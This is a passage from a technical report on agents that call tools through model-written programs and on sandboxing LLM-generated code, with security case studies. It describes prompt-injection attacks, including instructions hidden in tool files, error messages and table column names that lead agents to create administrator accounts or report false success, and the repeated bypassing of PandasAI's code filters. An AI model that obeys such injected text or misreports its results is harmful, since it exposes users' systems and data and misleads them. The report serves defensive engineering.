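The idea became well known through CodeAct. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested it on 17 models in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, comparing Python with the two usual formats for single calls, plain text and JSON (a text format for structured data). When each task needed only one call, Python did about as well as the other formats, or better, for most models.

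They then wrote 82 tasks that typically needed several calls to several tools, and allowed ten turns for each. The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% with Python, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. It also needed about two fewer turns on average with Python. Python was best or equal best for 12 of the 17 models. But none of the open models of the time solved more than 16% of the tasks in any format, so their results are of little use for comparing the formats.

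CodeAct's programs could call the tools and also import any Python package the model knew, which Wang and colleagues present as an advantage. In this report's terms, CodeAct is direct code generation with some extra functions, and part of its gain may have come from ordinary Python rather than from better use of the tools.

Commercial versions followed, built largely around the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data through programs called MCP servers. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes an agent that copies a meeting transcript from a file store into a sales database. With single calls, the whole transcript passes through the model twice, which can add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. A program written by the model can pass the transcript directly from one tool to the other. The surrounding software can also replace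 names and email addresses with placeholders before anything reaches the model, then restore the real values when the program passes them to another tool. But Anthropic warns that running the model's code requires a sandbox, resource limits and monitoring, which single calls do not need.

The internet company Cloudflare restricts the program more explicitly. *Code Mode*, by Varda and Pai, describes how the company's software turns each tool into a function in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, and gives the model a single tool that runs code. The software runs the code in an isolate, a lightweight compartment that starts in a few milliseconds, and discards it afterwards. Inside the isolate, the standard functions for contacting the internet produce errors, and the program can reach the outside world only through objects that represent the connected tools. The supervising software keeps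 the passwords and keys for those tools, so the program cannot leak them.

Programmatic tool calling is meant to let code combine steps without giving it access to anything except the tools. Cloudflare's design comes closest to this goal, which can be met only if the runtime (the software that executes the program) blocks all other access. Otherwise, the method is as risky as direct code generation.

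### Tools that are too broad

Even a perfect runtime still lets a program use its tools in any way they allow, and some tools allow a lot. The main example in Anthropic's documentation is a function called `query_database`, which accepts any SQL the model writes, so it is direct code generation again in a different language. A function in Varda and Pai's example server fetches the contents of any web address. A program that also had access to private data could send some of it out by including it in the address, even though the isolate itself has no internet connection.

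A later Cloudflare post, *Code Mode*, takes the idea much further with a server that has only two tools, one for searching the company's entire API and one for using it. Their descriptions take about 1,000 tokens, compared with 1.17 million if every operation were a separate tool. However, the program can now request any operation the API offers, so Cloudflare's *Code Mode MCP server patterns* warns that "Code execution does not replace authorization" and tells developers to check permissions inside the tools, before an operation takes effect.

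Loops create a further problem for tools that return only aggregates. As the earlier example showed, a few averages can reveal one director's salary. With single calls, an attacker needs several round trips for each employee, so a limit on turns soon ends the attempt. A program could do the subtraction for every employee in a single run and print the whole payroll, even though each tool still returned only aggregates. Limiting the number of tool calls, rather than turns, would help somewhat. Anthropic counts each call from a program separately towards its rate limits, but those limits are not meant to protect confidential data.

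A person also has fewer chances to approve each change, because the model does not stop between calls. The approval step therefore has to be built into the tool. Some research systems go further and replace Python with an interpreter that accepts only tool calls and simple logic.

### Fourteen models, 309 tasks

The broadest comparison so far is *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, August 2026), by four researchers at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers. They tested 14 models from Anthropic and OpenAI on the same 309 tasks, both with single calls and with programs. The tasks came from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of whether a model chooses the right functions and fills in their arguments correctly. A task counted as correct only if every required call was present with the right arguments.

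Eleven of the 14 models did at least as well with programs as with single calls. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra, gained the most, at 10.6 percentage points each. But the overall average was lower with programs (77.0%) than with single calls (78.6%), because the other three models did far worse with programs. GPT-4o fell from 81.9% to 55.0%, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini fell by about 20 and 24 points respectively.

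All three failed because they often wrote a backslash and the letter n where a program needed a new line, which made any script longer than one line invalid. The experiment allowed only one attempt per script, so the model never received the error message. A product that returned the message, or accepted programs in a more forgiving format, might have avoided many of these failures.

Patel and colleagues also ran three smaller tests. The table gives the average accuracy for each, calculated from their per-model results with equal weighting. The last two columns leave out the three models that had trouble with line breaks.

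| Test | Tasks | All 14, single calls | All 14, programs | Other 11, single calls | Other 11, programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 309 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 78.0 | 82.3 |
| Chains of 2 to 20 calls | 52 | 87.9 | 85.3 | 87.6 | 89.7 |
| 7 to 48 independent calls | 32 | 96.0 | 98.2 | 95.2 | 98.6 |
| Only the relevant functions listed | 31 | 83.6 | 72.6 | 82.7 | 78.9 |
| 128 functions listed | 31 | 81.3 | 78.1 | 80.1 | 79.5 |

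The last two columns make programs look better than they should, because they exclude models for doing badly with programs. They are still probably the better guide to current models, as only older or smaller ones had the fault. Even in these columns, programs lead by only about four points on the main test and by less on chains. When the list grew to 128 functions, programs gained accuracy and single calls lost a little. The paper presents this as a sign of robustness, but programs started much lower and were still slightly behind at the end.

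### Chains, parallel calls and cost

In the results for chains, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.5% with single calls to 73.1% with programs, a loss of eight tasks out of 52, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 90.4% to 88.5%, a loss of one. These drops contradict Patel and colleagues' statement that all five Anthropic models matched or beat single calls in all three of the smaller tests. Among the newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 gained seven tasks and Claude Sonnet 5 gained eight. Haiku 4.5's poor result is perhaps unsurprising, since Anthropic's documentation lists it among the models that do not support programmatic tool calling.

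The same sentence in the paper covers the three GPT-5.6 models, two of which also did slightly worse on chains. Of the 14 models, six did better with programs, seven did worse and one did equally well. The paper reports an 18.8-point advantage for programs on chains of twelve or more calls, but only ten of the chains had thirteen or more.

A more basic problem is that the tools only returned the arguments they received. In one chain, the model had to find the circumference of a circle and use it as the side of a square. A working tool would have returned the circumference for the program to pass on, but here the model had to put the formula in its program instead. That is possible in geometry, but a model cannot work out the median rainfall in a file it has not opened. The chain test therefore leaves out the most important step in data analysis, using a real result from one call in the next.

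For independent calls, programs did at least as well as single calls in 13 of 14 models, but in ten of those both methods scored 100%. The clear exception was GPT-5, which scored 71.9% with single calls and 96.9% with programs. With single calls, it began to leave some out when a task needed more than 13. Claude Sonnet 5 made up to 70 calls in one reply without leaving any out, but it failed a quarter of the tasks with 72 calls and all of those with 100. With programs, it got all of these tasks right. GPT-5.6-Sol made 100 separate calls without trouble, so failing at high call counts is a weakness of particular models, not a fixed limit of single calls.

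Programs used more tokens than single calls until a task needed about 26 calls, because the instructions for writing programs are long. At 48 calls, programs used 3,535 tokens and single calls used 5,097. On chains, programs needed 1.5 times as many input tokens but took roughly half the time for 13 of the 14 models. In most data analysis, programs would start saving tokens well before 26 calls, because the tools tested here returned almost nothing. In the travel example, 20 calls return some 2,000 expense lines, and keeping those out of the model's input saves far more tokens than the instructions use.

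Each of the smaller tests has only 31 to 52 tasks, so Patel and colleagues treat the results for single models as rough indications. They did not measure security. Their scripts ran in an ordinary shell process, and they describe nothing that would have stopped a script from doing more than calling the tools. The experiment shows that recent models can express tool calls as code about as accurately as in the usual format. It did not test them in a runtime that rejected everything except tool calls, where a model used to unrestricted Python might keep trying to import unavailable libraries.

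### Ten tool servers

In *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) at Ben-Gurion University tested working tools. They connected agents to ten MCP servers, including a unit converter, a weather service, Wikipedia and scientific computing tools. They used 20 tasks that needed one server, ten that needed two and four that needed three. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, all old by the time the study appeared in February 2026.

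Agents that wrote programs used fewer tokens, fewer turns and less time on average. Agents making single calls often needed dozens of turns, while most programs finished in one. Part of that difference comes from how turns were counted, since a whole program was one turn however many tools it called. The reduction in tokens is more informative, and it grew as tasks involved more servers. But unusually slow runs were more common with programs, mostly when the agent had to search many servers for the right tools.

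Three language-model judges, all based on GPT-4o, scored how well each agent completed its tasks. Both methods scored similarly on most tasks, but programs did worse on some of the three-server tasks, typically because the model had left out a condition when it planned the whole analysis in advance. An agent making single calls could notice the problem partway through and adjust. This is a plausible weakness of programs, but four such tasks are too few to show how common it is.

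### Sixteen attack classes and four demonstrations

Felendler and colleagues also list 16 classes of attack on agents that write programs, and sort them by the stage at which they take effect.

| Stage | Classes | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the tools | 2 | Names of files or tools contain instructions, or mislead the model about what a tool does |
| Writing the program | 2 | Text in the request, the data or an error message steers the code |
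| Running the program | 3 | A tool's output becomes part of a command or of the code, sometimes in disguised form |
| Using the result | 3 | False values, malformed results or false permissions corrupt later decisions |
| Effects on the system | 6 | The program runs arbitrary code, calls system functions, leaks data, leaves its folder, exhausts resources or tries to escape the sandbox |

The six in the last row mostly result from the other ten, so the total somewhat overstates the number of entry points. A good sandbox addresses most of those six but few of the other ten.

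The researchers carried out one attack from each of the first four stages on a test database server they had built. In the first, misleading text among the tool files made the agent reverse a condition in its query, so it returned the wrong people but reported success. The second used tool descriptions that prescribed an impossible sequence of steps, so the agent kept rewriting a program that could never work. In the third, a tool returned another person's key, so the agent looked up the wrong person's access rights. The fourth hid an instruction in an error message, and the agent responded by creating an administrator account.

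None of these attacks required escaping the sandbox. In the last one, the agent used only functions that the server offered, including one that adds users and one that grants access. The user had asked only for a list of people, so under the principle of least privilege the agent would have had neither function. With read-only tools, the same attack could not create an account, although the first and third attacks could still produce wrong answers.

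The paper's summary table marks the first two attacks as working against both single-call agents and agents that write programs, and the last two as working only against agents that write programs. The reasons for this difference are not very convincing. The false key doesn't require code, since a model making single calls would also copy it from one result into the next call and look up the wrong person. Felendler and colleagues argue that the fourth attack depends on the loop in which an agent rewrites a failed program, and that single-call agents treat an error only as feedback. But the model reads that feedback and could respond by calling the function that adds users. The paper reports no attack success rate for either kind of agent, so the table is weak evidence that single calls are safer.

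The third row of the table above shows a real difference. If a program inserts a tool's output into a command, or runs it as code, whoever controls the output can control the program. Anthropic's documentation warns of this danger too. With single calls, text can't be executed this directly unless the tool itself is badly written. But single calls expose the model to more of what the tools return.

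The paper's proposed defences combine a check of the code before it runs, a container, resource limits, and a second language model that screens tool descriptions and results. They blocked all four demonstrations in every trial. Felendler and colleagues did not test the defences against an attacker who knows about them, and the second model may also be open to prompt injection.

### Which tasks suit which method

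Programs work best when the model can state the rule for every step in advance, such as when it repeats one operation for many items or filters and sums a large result. Felendler and colleagues found that programs and single calls both completed simple chains well, but programs did so more cheaply. Single calls are better when the model must read one result before deciding what to do next, for instance when it judges which of several articles is relevant. In the same study, single-call agents sometimes did better on tasks with Wikipedia and Reddit, where much of the work is reading and summarising.

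Anthropic's own measurements follow the same pattern. On a project-management test with 75 tools, programs reduced input tokens by about 38% without changing accuracy. On simulated customer service, where each turn needs one or two calls in sequence, accuracy was again unchanged, but programs cost about 8% more. Anthropic sells the product, so the unfavourable figure is perhaps more credible.

An agent that makes single tool calls can run out of steps before it finishes a long procedure. Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Simulate to Generalize* while producing training data at Apple. An agent solved invented tasks in everyday applications, such as removing every item over 20 dollars from a shopping cart, while another language model simulated the applications' responses. The agent had 50 steps for each task. It wrote Python in one run and made single calls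 in JSON in the other.

With single calls, 2,055 of the 7,979 failures (25.8%) came from reaching the step limit, compared with one of 4,244 with Python. About 13.5% of all single-call runs ended at the limit. Among the runs that finished, a judge rejected 32% with single calls and 22% with Python. Lee and colleagues attribute some of those rejections to the number of steps as well, because an agent that tracks many values across many turns may drop a condition or use an outdated number.

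The two runs used different sets of tasks, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain a difference of 2,055 to one. The simulator broke down more often with Python, partly because a program could make more calls in a single step than the simulator could handle. A real database could have the same problem if a badly written loop sent it thousands of queries.

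Programs also help a recent and much stronger model. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra as the controller of a robot and reports a 14% higher success rate with code, using 65% fewer tokens. Each piece of code carried out an average of 2.1 physical actions, such as moving or grasping, compared with 0.65 for each reply in the single-call version. In that version, the model combined two physical actions in only 45 of 18,585 replies. But some of the gain from code came from functions that the model wrote because the tool list lacked them. A strict runtime would still allow such functions for calculations, but not for anything that needs new access to files or the network.

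### Data analysis remains untested

Programs suit many questions about data. In InData's Hard question about water use, the wording fixes every step in advance, so the model never needs to judge an intermediate result. But if the data is messier and a column mixes two units of measurement, a program that averages the column will print a wrong number without warning. A model making single calls might notice an odd maximum along the way. A model writing programs can do the same if it first writes a short program to inspect the column, but then some of the data returns to the model's input.

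Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two methods on real data analysis with the same restricted tools. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* comes close in its tasks, in which agents work on several databases at once. The agents could query each database independently but seldom did so in parallel, although Gemini-3.1-Pro once made 100 calls in a single turn. All of them could also write Python freely, so the benchmark can't isolate the effect of programs that call only predefined tools.

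InData already has most of what such a test would need. A researcher could let models write programs that call its 100 functions, in a runtime that blocks everything else, and compare their scores with the existing ones for single calls and free Python. If the programs scored almost as well as free Python, most of InData's accuracy gap would come from making calls one at a time, and designers could close it without giving the model more access to the data. If they scored close to single calls, the more likely problem would be the tools, and designers would have to write better ones.

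## Filtering code and isolating it: PandasAI and Pigment

A runtime that blocks everything except approved operations is hard to build for an ordinary programming language such as Python. Developers have tried two approaches. A filter inspects a program before it runs and rejects it if it looks dangerous. Isolation runs the program in an environment where it can access very little. PandasAI, an open-source library for asking questions about tables, relied on a filter, and researchers repeatedly found ways past it. Pigment, which sells business-planning software, also began with a filter but added isolation before offering the feature to customers.

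### How PandasAI's filter failed

PandasAI sends the user's question to a language model, which returns Python or SQL, and runs that code. Unless the developer sets up stricter isolation, the code runs inside the application's process, with access to the same files, passwords and network connections. Early versions checked the code's imports against a list of permitted modules (units of ready-made code). The list included pandas but not `os`, the module that Python programs use to access the operating system.

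An outside researcher publicly reported weaknesses in PandasAI on April 29, 2023, according to the timeline in NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems*. Pandas can read and write files itself, so a program could overwrite a file without importing anything forbidden. Parts of pandas also import `os`, so a program that has loaded pandas can reach `os` through it, without the import statement that the filter checks for.

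More flaws followed, each listed in CVE, a public catalogue of security flaws. In version 0.8.0 and earlier, a crafted question could run arbitrary code (GitLab's *CVE-2023-39660*, 2023). Another flaw was in a function called `_is_jailbreak`, whose name suggests that it was part of the defences (OSV's *PYSEC-2026-447*, 2026). A third affected a feature for generating artificial data. An attacker could put an English description of a program into a table, and PandasAI would generate that program and run it. The maintainers had already tried to restrict code execution after the first of these flaws (OSV's *CVE-2024-23752*, 2024).

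In 2024, NVIDIA's AI red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, examined an internal analytics tool that used PandasAI. The team wrote a request that passed a check on permitted topics and got the model to return a program the team had chosen. The program reached the operating system through a library that PandasAI allowed, and the team disguised its command so that a text scan would miss it. In another demonstration, the team replaced the language model with a few lines of code that always returned the same hostile program, and PandasAI ran it. A model that resisted such requests might have made the first attack harder, but the filter would still have been flawed.

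NVIDIA reported the problem on June 27, 2024, and the maintainers released a first fix on July 16. The release notes collected in Safety's *Pandasai* show that version 2.2.9 added a "security agent" and that version 2.2.10 extended the list of forbidden terms by two module names and two functions that can disguise text. The agent tries to identify questions that could produce malicious code, according to PandasAI's *Introduction to the Advanced Security Agent*. But it relies on a language model to do so, and NVIDIA warns that attackers can get past this check as well.

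On November 20, the maintainers confirmed that they had blocked the original demonstration. Five days later, NVIDIA sent them a new one that still worked. The CERT Coordination Center published the official notice, *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025), on February 11, 2025, more than 21 months after the first public report. The flaw was numbered CVE-2024-12366 and given a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, which INCIBE's *CVE-2024-12366* (2025) classes as critical.

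The CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and software makers handle such reports, traced the problem to the library's design. PandasAI 2.4.3 and earlier treated whatever code the model produced as safe, so anyone who could type a question could potentially take over the machine. In response, the maintainers added a security setting with three levels (standard, advanced and none) and released a separate sandbox.

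### A sandbox that is off by default

The sandbox runs the code in a Docker container with no network connection, limited resources and restricted file access. PandasAI's *Privacy & Security* strongly recommends it in cases that include public applications, untrusted users and sensitive data. However, developers have to install it separately and pass it to the library.

This became more serious with version 3. In March 2026, the vulnerability database VulDB accepted a user's report that the maintainers had removed the old code checks when they moved towards the Docker sandbox, but had never made the sandbox the default. A standard installation would then have neither protection. The report, VulDB's *Sinaptik AI PandasAI >= 3.0.0 Code Injection (CWE-94)* (2026), led to a new CVE entry. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-4998* (2026) records that the company behind PandasAI did not respond when contacted.

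Researchers also found problems with the SQL that PandasAI 3.0.0 runs. One concerns the function that decides whether a query is safe, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-4997* (2026) lists no vendor fix for it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-30273* (2026) covers a separate SQL injection flaw. Replacing a weak filter with a sandbox was the right direction, but users who upgrade without turning the sandbox on are worse off.

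### The same pattern in other libraries

LangChain, a popular toolkit for building applications on language models, also had its fixes bypassed. Its component PALChain runs Python that a model writes. After the developers fixed one way of running arbitrary code, someone found a way around the fix (GitLab's *CVE-2023-44467* (2023)). The developers fixed that too, but Averlon's *CVE-2024-27444* describes how an attacker could bypass the second fix through attributes that Python gives to its objects.

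LlamaIndex, another toolkit, had a code execution flaw in its `PandasQueryEngine`, which works much like PandasAI (OSV's *GHSA-2xxc-73fv-36f7* (2023)). Later versions ran the generated code through `safe_eval` and `safe_exec`, functions that allowed imports from only nine libraries. But six of the nine, including pandas, were large outside libraries. HiddenLayer's *Safe_eval and safe_exec allows for arbitrary code execution* (2024) points out that pandas can read and write files anywhere the user can, and can load files, even from a web address, in a format that runs code when opened.

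In HiddenLayer's scenario, the attacker publishes a table with an instruction hidden in a column name and waits for someone to analyse it. `PandasQueryEngine` shows the model the first rows, the model follows the instruction, and the filter passes the resulting program because it uses only pandas. LlamaIndex replied that the component belonged to an experimental package with prominent warnings, and that its policy excluded such packages from CVE entries.

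Vanna.AI, a library that turns questions into SQL, relied on a prompt in place of a code filter. The security company JFrog first looked for a way to misuse the queries, but found a worse problem in the charts. Vanna.AI had the model write Python to draw each result and ran that Python directly, with little more than the prompt's instructions to restrain it. Charts were on by default, so a developer who installed the library for its SQL could unknowingly expose their system to arbitrary code execution. JFrog's *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024) reports that the maintainer responded with a guide to securing installations.

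These may be extreme cases, but the combination behind them is common. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined GitHub security advisories for software that uses language models and found that 37% involved prompt manipulation together with poor handling of the model's output and the ability to execute something.

### Why filters cannot be the main boundary

A Python program can inspect and change much of the environment it runs in. *Sandboxing Untrusted Python* explains that code can recover functions a developer has removed, by following links between objects or reading the records that an error leaves behind. It can also assemble a forbidden name while it runs, so the name never appears in the text the filter checks. Blocking known tricks does not prevent code from using new ones.

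The libraries are a risk even without tricks, because the pandas functions that analysts need to load files can also load the wrong files. Vizro-AI, a tool that generates charts, therefore also forbids common file formats and the functions that read or write them. This is safer, and feasible if the application loads the data itself. Vizro-AI's documentation still advises users to run the code in a virtual machine or container.

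By Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory, no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it will ever perform a given action. A filter for unrestricted Python must therefore miss some hostile programs or reject some harmless ones. Users notice when a filter rejects harmless code. In *Unable to use Seaborn when asking the LLM to graph*, toaster9996 reported that LlamaIndex refused to draw a chart, and a reply explained that the error appears when the component classifies the generated code as unsafe.

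A filter can also rewrite code, not just accept or reject it. *STELP* (2026) presents a system that translates generated code into a version with safeguards and blocks the parts it flags as faulty or malicious. This could catch more, but any dangerous behaviour the translator does not detect still gets through unless something else contains it.

NVIDIA concluded that filtering is useful as an extra layer but that only isolation can serve as the security boundary. The evidence strongly supports this for ordinary Python with ordinary libraries. An attacker needs only one route to the operating system that the filter's developers did not foresee. A filter can be much more reliable if the language it checks leaves out most of Python, but then the model can't use pandas.

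### Why Pigment chose generated code

Pigment's Analyst agent originally used predefined tools for simple calculations, such as variance analysis. Each new kind of analysis would have required another tool. In *Sandboxing LLM-generated code execution* (June 2026), Blondel, Busser and Loisel describe how the company chose generated Python instead. A trial convinced them that the agent's next release would not be viable without it.

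They give no accuracy figures, so their account doesn't show how large the capability gap was. It does point to the work of writing, checking and maintaining every predefined tool, which InData did not measure.

The engineers first listed the risks. A user could steer the model, deliberately or by accident, into reading sensitive data, sending it elsewhere, contacting internal services, attacking other systems or using up computing power. They also required the system to run on developers' machines and in the company's cloud, with little delay and without a new outside provider.

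For the trial, they used the existing library `llm-sandbox`, which runs code in containers and can first check it against text patterns. They allowed only pandas and numpy, a library for numerical work. The trial ran on a staging system that held no customer data and admitted only employees, so a successful attack would have done limited damage.

Their filter banned import statements, and the surrounding software added the two permitted imports itself. The model kept writing imports however the engineers worded the prompt. Each time, the system created a container, rejected the program and deleted the container. A quick check for imports before creating the container solved this. The filter also helped capability, because it returned the reason for each rejection and the model could then write another program.

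Blondel and colleagues knew that generated code could reach `os` indirectly through pandas, the same weakness that NVIDIA had exploited in PandasAI. They accepted this risk for the trial, but for production they relied on the infrastructure around the program to enforce security, rather than on checks of the program's text. With only a few weeks until the release, they ranked the protections by risk and cost, and left resistance to the most complex attacks until last.

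### Timeouts and separate processes

The simplest way to contain a program is to run it in a separate process and stop it after a few seconds. This protects the main application from crashes and endless loops. It does very little against an attack, because the new process normally has the same permissions as the application that started it, so it can read the same files, use the same network and find the same passwords. Reading a password file takes a few milliseconds, so an attack can succeed before even a short timeout ends the process.

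All Hands AI, which makes software for coding agents, provides a function that tests generated code with a default time limit of 10 seconds. A guard disables various destructive functions and can cap memory use, but the documentation warns that it "is NOT a security sandbox". The guard prevents a faulty program from spoiling a test, for instance by deleting files, but a hostile program could get around restrictions that exist only inside Python.

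An operating system can restrict a process much more strictly. *Sandlock* (2026) uses Linux features that require no administrator rights to limit which files and network addresses a program can reach. It aims to start in under 10 milliseconds, because a container or virtual machine can take disproportionately long to set up for a Python program that runs for 50 milliseconds. It can also capture changes to files, show them to the user and then keep or discard them, which would suit an agent that cleans data. The program still runs directly on the machine's own kernel, though.

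### Containers, gVisor and small virtual machines

The kernel is the central part of an operating system and controls memory, files, devices and the network. Programs send it requests called system calls. Anyone who takes control of the kernel controls the whole machine, so sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel a program can reach.

A container gives a program its own view of the file system, processes and network. It runs any Python library and starts quickly, but it shares the host's kernel. A flaw in that kernel can let a program escape and gain access to the host, and often to the other containers on it.

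gVisor, the system that Pigment added, places a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel runs as an ordinary program (in "user space") and handles most system calls itself, so an attacker usually has to break it before reaching the real one. *Sandlock* notes a cost in speed, and in compatibility with software that depends on subtle details of system calls.

A small virtual machine, or microVM, runs its own complete kernel on simulated hardware. To reach the host, an attacker has to escape the software that simulates the hardware. Amazon runs customers' code in Firecracker microVMs, and so do the agent sandboxes E2B and Vercel Sandbox, according to *SideKernel* (2026). NVIDIA considers this approach robust but demanding in resources and engineering.

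In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared five products on the same Linux server with their default settings. They ran a short pandas and numpy job 100 times in each and counted how many different system calls reached the host. They also tested how many of 14 features a program could reach, all of which attackers have used to take over a kernel or escape from a container.

| Product | Kind of sandbox | Different system calls reaching the host | Risky features reachable, of 14 |
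|---|---|---|---|
| Arrakis | microVM | 8 | 12 |
| E2B | microVM (Firecracker) | 13 | 7 |
| microsandbox | microVM | 25 | 11 |
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 41 | 5 |
| Daytona | Container | 62 | 11 |

Measured by system calls, the microVMs expose the least of the host and the container exposes the most, as expected. On the other count, gVisor does best and Arrakis does worst, behind even the container. Andronchik and Lokhmakov warn that a reachable feature is not necessarily exploitable, since that also depends on the kernel inside the sandbox. In a microVM, a flaw in that inner kernel would normally give an attacker control of only the virtual machine. Arrakis's count of 12 therefore does not mean that it is weaker than a container, but it does show that the label "microVM" guarantees less than it seems to.

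Updates can matter as much as the kind of sandbox. The self-hosted version of E2B had kept the same default release of Firecracker for 399 days, while Daytona's standard installation included the recent fixes to its container software. The virtualisation software in microsandbox has no published flaws, but nobody seems to have searched it systematically, so Andronchik and Lokhmakov leave it unranked on that measure. Their comparison covers only operators who run untrusted code on their own machines. It does not cover attacks by one customer on another, which a company like Pigment must also prevent.

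### WebAssembly and the cost of starting

WebAssembly is a format for programs that run inside a small virtual machine with tightly controlled memory. The virtual machine simulates no hardware and has no kernel of its own. The program can use only what the surrounding application gives it, so a developer can withhold access to the network and to all but one folder. An attacker would need to find a flaw in the WebAssembly software or exploit something the developer did provide.

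Pydantic's *Comparison to Alternatives* gives start-up times for several methods, most of them measured on a laptop in September 2026. Each time runs from requesting a new sandbox to receiving the result of 1 + 1.

| Method | Time to first result | Python libraries | Pydantic's security rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same process as the application | 0.1 ms | Any | None |
| Separate process | 30 ms | Any | None |
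| Python in WebAssembly, prepared in advance | 16 ms | Many, but those with compiled parts need a special build | Strict |
| Docker container | 195 ms | Any | Good |
| Daytona's hosted sandbox | 1,500 ms | Any | Strict |
| Pyodide on a server | 2,700 ms | Almost all | Poor |

Pydantic's ratings deserve some caution because it sells a competing product, Monty, though it publishes its methods. Monty is a restricted Python interpreter that starts in under a millisecond but runs no outside libraries. Most of the start-up times are single measurements. The Daytona figure covers a whole hosted service rather than one kind of isolation, so the table gives no start-up time for a microVM alone.

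The limit on libraries is probably the main obstacle to using the fast WebAssembly option for data analysis, because pandas and numpy both have compiled parts. Pyodide, another version of Python for WebAssembly, supports nearly all libraries but takes far longer to start. On a server, it also relies on the surrounding JavaScript software to restrict the program, which is why Pydantic rates it poorly.

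Pyodide can run in the user's browser instead. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* recommends this for drawing charts, because a hostile program stays within the browser's sandbox and cannot affect the server or other users. It also reduces the server's workload. But the browser has to receive the data, so this suits only users who are allowed to see every row. In NVIDIA's example, the page also downloads extra libraries, which requires some network access.

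### What the program can reach from inside

Even the strongest isolation from the host does not protect data that the program can read and send out. Pigment therefore also controls what the sandbox contains and what it connects to.

Pigment's sandboxes cannot connect to the internet, the company's internal systems or each other. This stops a program from sending data to an outside address or attacking an internal database, but it also prevents the program from downloading a missing library or fetching its own data. The program's printed output still returns to the agent. The prompt instructs the model to print only the results, but it cannot enforce this, and data can also leave through any other permitted route.

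The sandboxes hold no passwords, keys or permissions. This is stronger protection than letting a program use a key it cannot see. Docker's sandboxes for coding agents, for example, can pass on requests to sign things with the user's private keys, so a hostile program could request signatures without ever seeing the keys.

The data arrives as a copy in a CSV file, so a program that overwrites it does not damage the original. The sandbox's main file system is read-only, and programs can write only to temporary storage in memory. A program can still read everything in the file, so under the principle of least privilege, the surrounding software should leave out any rows and columns that are not needed to answer the question.

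Limits on processor time and memory stop a badly written query from slowing down other users' work, although a large legitimate analysis may also reach those limits. They apply to each sandbox, so one user could still start many sandboxes. Preventing that would require a separate limit per user, which Blondel and colleagues do not mention.

Each sandbox runs one program and is then deleted along with its files. A hostile program therefore cannot leave behind anything that affects the next user, and one customer's data cannot appear in another's session. However, the system has to start a new sandbox and reload the data for every program, even when the model is only correcting a small error.

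Together, these measures address most of the risks that led InData's researchers to reject generated code, but not its poor error handling and logging. Blondel and colleagues describe no test in which someone attacked the finished system, so the argument that it is secure depends on its design.

### Start-up time and large datasets

At first, each run in the trial needed a fresh container, which could be slow to start. If the cloud had to add another machine, that took more than 30 seconds, and the new machine needed another 8 to 12 seconds to download the sandbox's software. Users would be unlikely to accept such delays for a question about their sales.

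Pigment solved this by keeping dummy sandboxes running with the same software and share of memory as real ones. When a real sandbox needs to start, the system removes a dummy within milliseconds to make room, then starts another dummy in the background. A new sandbox now takes 1 to 2 seconds to start on average. The company pays for the idle dummies, and their number has to match demand, so the engineers monitor how many places are free.

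The first release could handle only a few thousand rows. That was enough for most uses, but some customers had hundreds of thousands. The engineers considered three ways to get larger tables from cloud storage into the sandbox.

| Method | Effect on security |
|---|---|
| The sandbox downloads the table itself | It needs internet access and keys to the company's storage |
| The agent's software downloads the table and copies it in | The sandbox needs no new access |
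| A separate service fetches the table for the sandbox | The sandbox can reach that one service, which checks each request |

They chose the second method. The data travels twice, which looked inefficient, but the agent's software already had access to the storage and copied files into sandboxes. Blondel and colleagues at one point call the third method the most secure, but the second seems at least as good, since it opens no network connection from the sandbox.

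The delay was small. A table with 990,000 rows and two columns took less than a second to download and copy, only 0.02 seconds longer than one with 500,000 rows. For a table of 1,000 rows, the extra step added about half a second to an analysis that took around 25 seconds in total. Wider tables would take longer, but Blondel and colleagues give no figures for them.

By those numbers, starting the sandbox and copying the data account for at most about a tenth of the user's wait. For Pigment, the larger burdens of isolation were the engineers' time and the idle machines.

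## Hosted code interpreters that let data out: Claude and Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Pigment gave its sandboxes no network connection. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS), which run code interpreters for outside customers, gave theirs some network access so that programs could install libraries or read stored files. In both cases, researchers showed that this access was enough to send a user's data to a stranger.

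### Protecting the machine and protecting the data

A sandbox that protects the host machine can still leak the data placed inside it. If information has a route out, a hostile program can leak a table it was given to read without escaping the sandbox. A hidden instruction in an uploaded file may be enough to make the model write such a program.

Getting data out of AWS's service did not require escaping from the virtual machine. The service runs each session in a Firecracker microVM, one of the stronger kinds of isolation. BeyondTrust (2026), a security company, praises this choice in the same report that describes how data got out.

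### Claude's approved domains

In September 2025, Anthropic released a feature that lets Claude write and run code on a user's files in a container on Anthropic's servers. Willison (2025) tried it on the day of release and reports in *My review of Claude’s new Code Interpreter* that requests to ordinary websites failed, but Claude could install a Python package. The approved domains listed on Anthropic's help page were the main package sites for Python and JavaScript, the code-sharing site GitHub, and two of Anthropic's own addresses. ChatGPT's interpreter had no internet access at the time.

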